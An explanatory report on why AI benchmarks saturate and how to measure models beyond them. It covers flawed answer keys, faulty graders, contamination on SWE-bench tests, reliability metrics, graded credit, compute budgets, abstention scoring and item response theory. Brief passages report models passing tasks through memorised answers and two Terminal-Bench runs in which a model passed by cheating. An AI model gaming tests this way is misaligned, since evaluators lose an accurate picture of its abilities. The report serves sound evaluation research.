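One repair to CritPt, a test of research-level physics, fixed a question that a small omission had invalidated. The question asked for the energy of a quantum magnet with interaction strength set to 1, but did not specify which of two common spin conventions to use. The conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four.

The models still made real mistakes on the corrected tests. On one HLE-Physics question, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts, but each time it added their reciprocals when the question asked for their sum. In another case it used a wavelength that the question said to exclude. Ansari and colleagues also found attempts in which a model applied a sound result outside the conditions where it holds.

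Another audit of Humanity's Last Exam, published in 2025 by FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, found that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. A later project, HLE-Verified, reported that scores rose substantially after experts corrected the exam. If 30% of the answer key were wrong across all subjects, the ceiling would be about 70%, and the leading score of 65.0% would leave little room for improvement. But the audits of physics, chemistry and biology are weak evidence about the other subjects, so the true ceiling could be a good deal higher.

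Even a new test written by leading specialists had errors in its answer key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have failed several, but when the organisers went back to the experts, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. In each of these cases, the model's answer matched the corrected solution. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

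The problem it missed is an odd one that gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it. No other model solved it either. Chandra and colleagues concede that the solution involves some play on the terms in the prompt. They also ran each model only once, so a second run might well give slightly different totals.

When a very strong model disagrees with the answer key, this can now be a sign of an error in either one. Suppose an expert's answer key is wrong on 5% of problems and a model is wrong on 2%, independently. In about 70% of their disagreements, only the key is wrong.

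### When the grading program is wrong

When a grading program rejects a correct answer, it usually records the same zero it gives a wrong one, so nobody notices the error unless someone reads the answer.

One PHYBench problem is to find the tension in a rope that holds three balls together while a fourth rests on top. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball. The answer key has √6P/18, which is an equivalent expression. PHYBench's grader measures how many edits it takes to turn one expression into the other, and it gave the answer zero points. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which both use fixed rules to compare expressions, faulty grading was the most common cause of failure.

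On CritPt, grading may matter even more. Artificial Analysis reported a score of 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol on 70 problems. Ansari and colleagues gave the model 56 of those problems in their original wording. It scored 82.6% when graded against solutions they had worked out themselves. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% overall. But the researchers had no access to the official key, so they could not trace which answers the original grading had rejected or why.

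Chandra and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by asking for numbers instead of formulas. Each question supplies values for the physical quantities, and the model must return a number that would be hard to guess. This removes the need to recognise equivalent expressions, but not every ambiguity. After the final runs, an automated check found two questions that did not fully specify their conventions, and the organisers changed the answer key to accept the conventions the models had used.

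Technical failures can also look like wrong answers. When Epoch AI ran Gemini 3 Pro on the old FrontierMath Tier 4, connection errors kept interrupting three of the 48 problems, and Epoch marked them as incorrect. The model scored 19%, or nine right answers, so three lost problems were a sizeable number by comparison. In TheoPhysEval, Claude Opus 5.5 failed one problem with internet access because it repeatedly hit its output limit, but it solved the same problem without internet access.

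Graders can also be too lenient and give a point for a wrong answer. This raises the score, and the error is even harder to find because auditors mostly look at failures.

### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write its own fix. To pass, this fix must succeed on hidden tests, most of which were written for the original one. OpenAI released this version in 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier test and kept 500.

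The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

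The most common flaw was a hidden test that required details the task never mentioned. One task was to make a drawing tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, so a programmer who solves the problem with a function of another name fails because the tests cannot start. Other hidden tests checked work that was not in the task description. In one case, the original fix had dealt with three separate problems, but the task described only one.

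If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks and the other 418 were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best models, which scored 19 points below 100%, would then have been less than three points below the highest possible score.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called edit_only, which the task description does not ask for. The model could pass this task because it had memorized information about what the developers eventually did. Its written reasoning mentions that the software gained such a parameter around version 4.1.

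OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about every task in the test. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI concluded that better scores increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen in training, and stopped reporting scores on the test.

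The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points to a possible strategic motive for OpenAI, since a contaminated test can make rivals look better. That is a fair reason for caution about the timing, but it does not account for the faulty tasks, which anyone can inspect. OpenAI's own model was also among those that had memorised answers.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and then had to withdraw the recommendation. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, dates the reversal to July 2026. Scores on the test's 731 public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of those tasks are broken.

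A score of 80.3% is surprisingly high for a test in that condition. Human reviewers considered 34.1% of the tasks broken. In 9.4% of all tasks, they saw the main fault as tests that were too lenient, which doesn't lower the highest possible score. About 25% had other faults, mostly ones that block correct solutions. If those tasks were impossible, no model could score above about 75%. The best model must therefore have passed some of them, either by guessing the unstated requirements or by remembering them. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI attached a warning about memorisation to GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score on the model's April launch page.

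### How contamination inflates scores

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a quarter of a test and would get 60% of the rest right. It scores 25 + 0.6 × 75 = 70%. A better model that has memorised the same quarter and would get 90% of the rest right scores 92.5%. Contamination has added 10 points to the weaker model's score and 2.5 to the better one's, so the gap between them has shrunk from 30 points to 22.5. Contamination therefore makes a test saturate sooner and reduces the measured differences between models before it does.

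A review summarised in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* found that 38% of benchmarks reuse material from existing benchmarks or exams, which models may already have seen in training. Keeping a test private blocks the most direct way for it to enter the training data, although Akhtar and colleagues found no clear effect on saturation.

Getting a model to recite an answer, as OpenAI did, proves that the model has seen it, but doesn't show how much this raised its score. Another method is to compare a model's results on questions that resemble its training data with its results on questions that don't. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, which found gaps of 32% to 62.5% on two older programming tests. Part of such a gap may arise because common kinds of problem are both easier and more frequent in the training data, rather than because the model has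 seen the answers.

FrontierMath allows a cleaner comparison because OpenAI, which paid for the test, has access to most of the solutions, while Epoch AI holds back the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 Pro had earlier solved 18% and 50% of these two groups on Tier 4, and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes that result as "no evidence of over-fitting".

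The comparison is too small to rule out a considerable effect. OpenAI had solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, which leaves 53 for comparison. The standard error of the difference gives a 95% interval of about −5 to 25 points for the 10-point gap. The results also come from the pre-audit version of the test.

Holding back solutions doesn't help if a model can find them elsewhere. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of the Tier 4 problems, and Epoch AI's preliminary analysis suggests that it had found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work.

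The most direct check for memorisation is a new test of the same kind, with items written after the developers collected the training data. LiveCodeBench, for example, sorts programming problems by date, so testers can use only those published after a model was trained. It is difficult to make the new items exactly as hard as the old ones, so GPT-6 Astra's lower score on the newer version of ExploitBench does not prove memorisation.

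Human results can help show how much a model's score depends on prior knowledge. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test based on Slay the Spire, a video game that is almost ten years old and that the models know a great deal about. GPT-6 Astra wins 17% of its games at the hardest setting. It wins 35% in the sequel, released in 2026, but the hardest setting there is easier. Top human players win an estimated 85% in the original and about 95% in the sequel, so their odds of winning improve by a factor of about 3.4, compared with about 2.6 for the model. If the model's skill had depended mainly on what it had read about the original, we would expect it to fall much further behind the humans in the sequel. The estimates are rough, but they suggest that prior knowledge gave the model a modest advantage at most.

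GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on TheoPhysEval with internet access and 92% without it. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature, including formulas that a human would have to look up. That is different from memorising the answers to the test problems, which were not public as far as they know. Nobody would accuse a physicist of cheating in an exam for knowing the formulas by heart, though it would be an advantage.

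### AI models as auditors of tests for AI models

Human experts are slow and expensive, so auditors increasingly use AI models to find errors in tests. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured the share of errors that AI checkers find in papers evaluating public policies. For papers with a single error, the share rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months. These figures come from a different field, and a detection rate doesn't measure how many false alarms a checker raises.

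The method is partly circular, because it uses a model's judgement to correct the test that measures the model. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), a test of unsolved research problems, uses AI evaluators and acknowledges that they may share errors, so their agreement does not show how often they are wrong. Likewise, if a model makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the answer key, the two agree and the error goes unnoticed. The risk grows when the experts use AI, as some of the contributors to TheoPhysEval did.

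Audits that examine only a model's failures have a related bias. In the example with 30 wrong keys out of 1,000, suppose the model's answers match ten of the wrong keys. An audit of its failures can find at most the other 20. Once the auditors remove those, a perfect model scores 970 out of 980, or 99%, while the audited model could reach 100%.

On four of their six tests, including HLE-Physics, Ansari and colleagues examined only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. On HLE-Physics, Sol was level with Claude Fable 5 before the audit and three points ahead after it. That lead could easily be chance on 116 questions, but choosing questions this way would be expected to favour Sol.

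OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro compared human and AI reviewers. An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 to be broken. None of the 286 flagged tasks had "not broken" as the engineers' most common verdict. The AI reviewers were therefore more cautious than the engineers about calling tasks broken, which is reassuring about false alarms. But the engineers reviewed only the flagged tasks, so the comparison does not show how many broken tasks the filter missed among the other 445.

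The engineers also had to form their own view of each task before they saw the AI analysis. This guards against a reviewer simply accepting a model's fluent argument and changing a correct key. Checking a random sample of the answers marked correct would turn up wrong keys that a model had matched.

Outsiders can seldom check whether auditors took such precautions. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks for either coding test, and argues that every leaderboard should come with a record of its audits and checks for leaked answers, plus a second score on any cleaner subset. Epoch AI began publishing benchmark reviews in October 2026. In one batch of eight, it verified one benchmark, found three flawed and did not have enough information to reach a verdict on the other four.

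## Can a saturated test be made to separate models again?

Correcting a test's answer key shows where its ceiling is, but the best models still score close to it. Instead of writing a harder test, testers can record more about each attempt than whether the final answer was right. They can run each item many times, reword it, measure how good a solution is, vary the model's budget, let it decline to answer, or read its reasoning. Some of these methods can show that one model is more capable than another. Others measure consistency, efficiency or caution, which a user may value more, but a model can have these qualities without being more capable.

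### Succeeding every time

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents (models that act through software tools) on customer-service requests. It proposes pass^k, the chance that a model completes a task in all of k independent attempts, averaged over tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits work such as programming, where tests can pick out a successful attempt. In customer service, a failed attempt can harm the customer even if other attempts would have succeeded, as when an agent wrongly cancels an airline booking.

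If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding k times in a row is p to the power k.

| Success per attempt | Ten in a row | A hundred in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If one model succeeds on 99% of attempts and another on 99.9%, the gap between them is 0.9 points on a single attempt but 54 points when they must succeed on all of a hundred independent attempts. This reliability is part of capability on long jobs. If a job has 100 steps that must all succeed, the model at 99% will fail it nearly two times out of three, unless it notices and corrects its mistakes.

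Repeated runs add new information because they show how the failures are spread over the items. Raising a score to a power or converting it to odds adds no information by itself.

Suppose two models both have an accuracy of 99%. One fails each item at random 1% of the time, while the other always fails the same 1% of items and always passes the rest. The first would pass 37% of items on all 100 of 100 attempts (its pass^100), and the second would pass 99%. Real models fall in between, so raising accuracy to the power k underestimates their pass^k. In the τ-bench shopping tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time. If every attempt at every task had independently had that chance of success, it would have completed a task eight times in a row only 2% of the time. It actually did so about 25% of the time, because some tasks were easy for it and others were nearly impossible.

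To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate for that task is the share of all possible selections of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For example, with five successes in six runs, 5 of the 15 selections of four runs contain only successes, so pass^4 is one third. Every selection contains at least one success, so pass@4 is 100%.

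*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied the measure to 18 recent models. The test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times. The third column below shows what pass^4 would be if failures were independent and equally likely on every question.

| Model | Accuracy | pass^4 if independent | pass^4 measured | All four versions, four times each |
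|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 91.5% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 89.6% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 87.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 69.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 22.3% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Almost all of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures are on questions it gets wrong every time, so requiring four correct answers out of four lowers its score by only 0.3 points. GPT-6.2 Sol answered slightly more questions correctly at least once in four attempts (98.4% against Astra's 97.9%), but fewer correctly all four times. Differences this small could be chance, but they illustrate how one model can be capable of answering as many questions as another but answer them less reliably.

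A model can fail the same question on every run because it has a persistent blind spot or because the answer key is wrong, so repeating the test doesn't show which is the cause. Kelly and colleagues therefore had another model review the failures, and it flagged only 3% of the responses marked wrong as possibly correct.

Measuring reliability can also change how models rank on tests that are far from saturated. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on single attempts, with 58.3%, but second on pass^20, with 46.9%. Kimi K3 completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was only 17.6%. Pass^20 figures from different papers may not be comparable, because papers can estimate it differently. This paper raises each task's success rate to the power 20, so a task with 19 successes out of 20 still counts for about 36%. GPT-5.2's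 pass^20 is therefore 11.75%, although it completed only 44 tasks (8.7%) in all 20 runs.

### Changing the wording of solved items

The last column of the table comes from a stricter test. Each question in *Humanity's First Exam* belongs to a family of four, an original and three variants with different names, clause order or picture details. The variants should test the same skill at the same difficulty, though the right answer may change. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts at each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

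Scoring by family separates some models that accuracy does not. GPT-6.2 Astra leads GPT-6 Astra by 1 point on accuracy, or about 0.9 standard errors, and by 9 points on families, or about 2.4 standard errors. (The standard errors are calculated from the published confidence intervals as if the two models had answered different questions.) The lead on families is nine times as large in points but less than three times as large in standard errors, so the gap in points makes the improvement look more certain than it is.

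The failures suggest that the top models usually have the skill but miss a detail. For each of the twelve best models, in 61% to 85% of the families where it failed at all, it failed on only one version and answered the other three correctly in all six runs. But different models often fail on the same version. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, although reviewers had checked it for ambiguity. An altered item may be harder than the original in a way its author didn't intend, in which case a drop in score would reflect the item as much as the model.

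Altering a published problem can also expose memorisation, because a model that has only stored the answer will get it wrong when the numbers change. In 8% of the wrong responses in this study, models gave the answer to a familiar version of a question, such as a well-known riddle, and missed the changed detail. Otherwise, the originals and their variants were about equally hard. Each of the twelve best models had a pass^4 on the variants within 4.5 points of its pass^4 on the originals. This doesn't show that those models haven't memorised older exams, because Kelly and colleagues wrote their originals from scratch and no model could have seen them in training.

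The absolute scores also overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept only questions and variants on which at least one model had failed in trial runs. People working with pen and paper answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, less than GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy on the full set, so sixteen successes in a row would be a demanding standard for them too.

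### Credit for beating the reference

Most agent benchmarks score each attempt as a pass or a fail. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) re-scored published runs from eight such benchmarks to see how much information pass/fail scoring loses.

Pass-or-fail marking is often too coarse to rank the leading models. On SWE-bench Verified, the coding test that OpenAI has retired, the top ten agents are within 3.6 points of one another and form a single tier, in which no statistical test can separate the others from the leader. The test still has failures to learn from, since the ten agents together solve only 91% of the tasks. Stricter tests help in part. They rejected 17.7% of the median agent's previously passing fixes, and the re-marked scores reduced the top tier from 23 agents to 5. Re-marking also reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs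 that had differed in score, but deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the order of neighbours was mostly noise both before and after the correction.

Pass/fail scoring also doesn't record how far a model exceeds the pass mark. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests in which entrants look for the best solution they can find to an optimisation problem. When Dong and colleagues set the pass mark at the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems and the top ten tied, although nearly half of all runs had beaten the median contestant. When they used the contest scores for the same runs, the top ten separated into three tiers.

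The obvious remedy is to raise the pass mark. When the mark is set at the contest winner's score, the newest models separate into two tiers, but 89% of the models released before 2026 score zero on every problem. On *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, raising the pass mark from 75% to 95% of the available credit cut the share of successful runs from 54% to 7% and left two of the 19 systems with no passes.

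Dong and colleagues propose a graded score instead:

score = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

J is the quantity the task measures, such as a program's running time. J_base is the baseline result, which scores 0, and J_ref is the result of a human or expert reference, which scores 1. Scores below 0 count as 0, scores above 3 count as 3, and a solution that fails a basic validity check gets 0 however fast it is.

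Suppose a program takes 100 seconds and an expert has cut that to 50.

| Running time achieved | Pass/fail against the expert | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| 80 seconds | 0 | 0.32 |
| 50 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| 25 seconds | 1 | 2 |
| 12.5 seconds | 1 | 3 |
| 5 seconds | 1 | 3 (4.3 before the limit) |

Each halving of the time adds one point. Because the score is logarithmic, it doesn't depend on the unit of measurement, and the points from successive improvements add up. The logarithm also keeps a few tasks from dominating the total. On ALE-Bench, the top 5% of tasks supplied 79% of the total with plain differences and 11% with logarithms. The limit of 3 prevents even a modest gain from producing an enormous score on tasks where the expert barely improved on the baseline.

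Graded credit helps mainly where many models have passed the reference. It raised the number of tiers in the top ten from one to three on ALE-Bench and from two to three on AlgoTune, where models speed up numerical programs. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, only about 11% of runs beat the reference, and the number of tiers fell from four to three. Graded credit can also separate models less well than pass/fail if testers average the scores badly. SWE-fficiency, another test of speeding up software, officially uses a kind of average in which failed tasks dominate. That average puts all seven models in one tier, while a simple pass mark separates them into four.

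Dong and colleagues re-ran 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and had the existing checks print the numbers they normally discard, to see what differences a pass can hide. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tied on passes. On a task about portfolio calculations, all their runs passed, but Opus's program was typically 10.9 times as fast as the original, compared with 1.3 times for the other two models' programs. On a task about restoring a neural network, the worst model's typical error was nearly forty times the best model's. Two runs in which a fourth model had passed by cheating also stood out in the printed numbers.

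These differences are large on single tasks, but they don't yet give a firm overall ranking. With only three attempts per task, the graded score separated one of the tied pairs, and that separation disappeared when the researchers counted only passing runs. The models also had no reason to exceed the requirement, so a smaller margin may reflect less effort rather than less ability.

Improving a result on one measure may worsen it on another requirement. In *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer-science research tasks, most runs whose final score beat the human reference still missed at least one required threshold. Dong and colleagues' validity check guards against this only if it covers every requirement that matters.

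Graded credit reveals greater capability when the measured quantity is worth having more of, because a much better solution to the same problem takes more of the skill being tested. Few existing tests measure anything like this. Dong and colleagues found such a quantity in 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks and in none of the 30 tasks they sampled from SWE-bench Verified. Exams like GPQA Diamond don't have one either, because a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong.

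### Scores at different budgets

A model's score depends on how much computing it may use. Testers usually measure this limit in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 briefing from the UK government's AI Security Institute, proposes that testers report a curve of scores at different limits instead of a single score.

Such curves often keep rising even at large token budgets. In AISI's tests of computer hacking, models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took 50 million. No model broke into one simulated network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, until the budget reached 30 million tokens. AISI had reported in March that success in its hacking tests rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. By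 that rule, going from 25 million tokens to 50 million adds about as many points as going from 1 million to 2 million, but takes 25 times as many additional tokens.

A low token limit can make models look weaker and closer together than they are. Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones. AISI estimated that the best models had an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take a human about 2 hours when limited to 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks that take about 14 hours when limited to 50 million. If a model's score is still rising when it reaches the token limit, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

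More computing doesn't help on every test. On HealthBench, which consists of conversations about health, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. Kelly and colleagues found a similar contrast in the reliability test. When they lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its family score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on questions about pictures. Some of a model's apparent steadiness therefore depends on how many tokens the user lets it use.

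Lowering the token limit per question may separate models again on a saturated test, although raising it can't increase their scores any further. Suppose two models both score 98% with a million tokens per question, and with 10,000 tokens one scores 90% and the other 70%. The first model needs less computation to reach the same result, but this doesn't show that it could solve a harder problem than the second. The score at which a model stops improving as the limit rises is better evidence of capability. A saturated test can't separate the models on that measure because both stop improving near the maximum score.

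Dong and colleagues found a 7.3-fold difference in tokens per run among agents tied at the top of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The typical cost of a run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. The cheapest agent used the model with the highest price per token, so choosing by token price would have misled a buyer. Companies also count tokens differently and change their prices, which makes token counts and costs hard to compare over time.

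Combining cost and quality in one number is risky. When Dong and colleagues tried it on ALE-Bench, the combined ranking of the newer models had a correlation of −0.35 with human contest ratings and mostly reflected how cheap the models were. Changing the weight given to cost also reversed the order of 129 of 137 neighbouring pairs, so they recommend reporting cost separately.

### Knowing when not to answer

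An ordinary exam gives the same zero to a wrong answer and to "I don't know". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* distinguishes between them. It has 3,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and reports three figures for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it.

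In autumn 2026, leading models guessed on between 4% and 59% of the questions they could not answer correctly. Two Gemini 4 models guessed least often. GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' November review of that model.

How much a model knows is separate from how readily it admits that it doesn't know. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score, 67, with an accuracy of 79%, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Those wrong answers make up roughly 57% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, which is its hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort has a hallucination rate of 4%, but it can't have answered more than about 65% of the questions correctly, or its net score would have put it in the top three.

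A low hallucination rate alone doesn't show that a model is strong, since a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would score a perfect 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third in the current ranking at 8%. In September, Artificial Analysis ranked the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B first, at 1%.

The net score is harder to game, but it rewards guessing whenever a model is more than 50% sure, because a guess that is right with probability p changes the expected score by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. A model that is 60% sure of each of ten answers will typically get four wrong, and all four count as hallucinations even though answering was the right decision under this scoring. A hospital that would rather have no answer than a wrong one needs a heavier penalty for wrong answers, and a different penalty may change the ranking.

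A net score can also rise without much growth in knowledge. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher than its predecessor, which Artificial Analysis (2026) attributes mainly to a fall in the hallucination rate from 92% to 51%, with only a modest gain in accuracy. The new model declined to answer much more often. Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and the avoidance of hallucinations separately in its overall index, giving accuracy twice as much weight.

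Adding an "I don't know" option to a saturated exam would do little to separate the best models. A model that gets 190 of the 198 questions on GPQA Diamond right has only eight left that could show whether it guesses or abstains. In October, Artificial Analysis instead removed the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores.

### Reading the correct solutions

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether language models that answer the same items correctly can still be told apart by how they reached their answers. The researchers took items that the three best models of one half-year had all solved, and collected correct solutions to those items from models released in the next half-year. They then tried to use these solutions to predict how well the newer models would do on harder items. Because every solution was correct,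 the scores could not help with the prediction.

The best method was to have another language model compare solutions in pairs and judge which came from the more capable model. Over 16 models and four subjects, its typical error was about 0.5 on the study's ability scale, compared with about 1.2 for a forecast that gave every new model the average ability of the older ones. Predictions based on the length and style of the solutions were less accurate, as were those based on grading each solution separately. Pairwise comparison worked best in coding and hacking. In science and mathematics, its improvement over the simple forecast was not statistically significant.

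This is evidence about capability in the ordinary sense, since the forecasts concern success on harder problems. But it depends on seeing the models' reasoning, which companies often keep secret. Hiding that reasoning increased the squared error roughly threefold or more in coding, hacking and science. For six models whose reasoning is secret, the comparisons still beat the simple forecast in coding.

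The method failed badly in mathematics in early 2025, when the first reasoning models in the study appeared. The judge had been calibrated on older kinds of model and placed all five reasoning models between 2.1 and 3.0 units too low. Leaving out their long reasoning only halved the squared error. The comparisons worked well for models that were simply better than their predecessors, but missed most of the improvement that came with a new way of solving problems.

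## Can tests of different difficulty be put on one scale?

When a test saturates, testers can write a harder one, but scores on the two tests are not directly comparable. A model that scores 40% on the hard test may be better than one that scores 95% on the easy test, and the two models may never have taken the same test. Item response theory, a statistical method that educational testers developed for human exams, addresses this problem by estimating the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on a single scale.

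### Ability, difficulty and slope

In a common version of the theory, the chance p that a model answers an item correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is a slope that sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. That chance follows an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. If the slope is 1, the chance is 73% for a model one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units above, and 99% at 4.6 units above. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^a, or about 2.7 when the slope is 1.

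The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Someone has to set both by convention, as Celsius did for temperature.

The curve also shows how much a single answer tells us about ability. A small increase in ability raises the chance of success by a × p(1 − p) times that increase, which is the steepness of the curve at that point. The chance variance of the result is p(1 − p), as it was for a score. The information in an item is the steepness squared, divided by the variance:

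information = (a × p(1 − p))² / (p(1 − p)) = a² × p(1 − p)

Information adds up over independent items, and the standard error of the estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the total information. With a slope of 1, a standard error of 0.2 units requires total information of 25.

| Chance of success on each item | Information per item | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
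| 80% | 0.16 | 156 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 526 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 2,525 |

An item that a model passes 99% of the time therefore gives about 1/25 as much information as one it passes half the time. Items that are far too hard are just as uninformative, because p(1 − p) is the same at 1% as at 99%.

A perfect score puts a lower limit on ability but no upper limit. Suppose a model answers 30 items of equal difficulty correctly, again with a slope of 1. A model with an ability less than about 2.3 units above the items' difficulty would do this less than 5% of the time. But the chance of a perfect score keeps rising with ability, so the best-fitting estimate is infinite.

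### How overlapping tests link models

In a hypothetical example, model A takes only an easy test, model C takes only a hard one, and model B takes both. Each test counts as one large item with a slope of 1.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not taken |
| Model B | 88% | 50% |
| Model C | not taken | 88% |

Model A's ability equals the difficulty of the easy test, which we can set at 0. Model B is 2 units above the easy test and level with the hard one, so the hard test has a difficulty of 2. Model C is 2 units above that, at 4. We can therefore estimate the gap between A and C as 4 units and predict the missing scores, which are about 12% for A on the hard test and 98% for C on the easy one.

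The link is only as precise as model B's scores. If the easy test has 100 items and B gets 88 right, one more or one fewer right answer moves B by about 0.1 units. If B gets 98 right, one more moves it by 0.7 units and one fewer by 0.4. The best links are therefore models that score in the middle range of both tests. Wrong answer keys cause extra error near the top. If they cap scores at 97%, the formula places a perfect model 3.5 units above the test, though it could be any distance above.

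### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies this method to published benchmark scores. The paper behind its index is by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and it uses the equation

score(m, b) = σ( α_b × (C_m − D_b) )

where σ is the logistic curve, C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A whole benchmark counts as a single item, and its score takes the place of the chance of success.

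The paper's data contain 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Ho and colleagues dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because those models provide few links between benchmarks. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

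The paper sets the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI's published index uses easier-to-read numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The choice of scale doesn't affect the ranking or the relative size of the gaps.

Saturated tests are still useful because they place older models on the scale. Using the paper's estimates, the equation predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. A model 0.55 units more capable than GPT-5 would score only 96%, so the test is nearly useless for comparing GPT-5 with its successors. But it can still measure the gap between GPT-4 and much weaker models that would score zero on FrontierMath. Harder tests then connect GPT-4 to GPT-5, and the chain of tests covers a range that no single test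 could. Each link adds error, so distances across the whole chain are less certain than those between neighbouring models.

The chain is weakest at its upper end. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had yet scored well on them. Almost all the scores lay on the flat bottom of the curve, where they contain little information.

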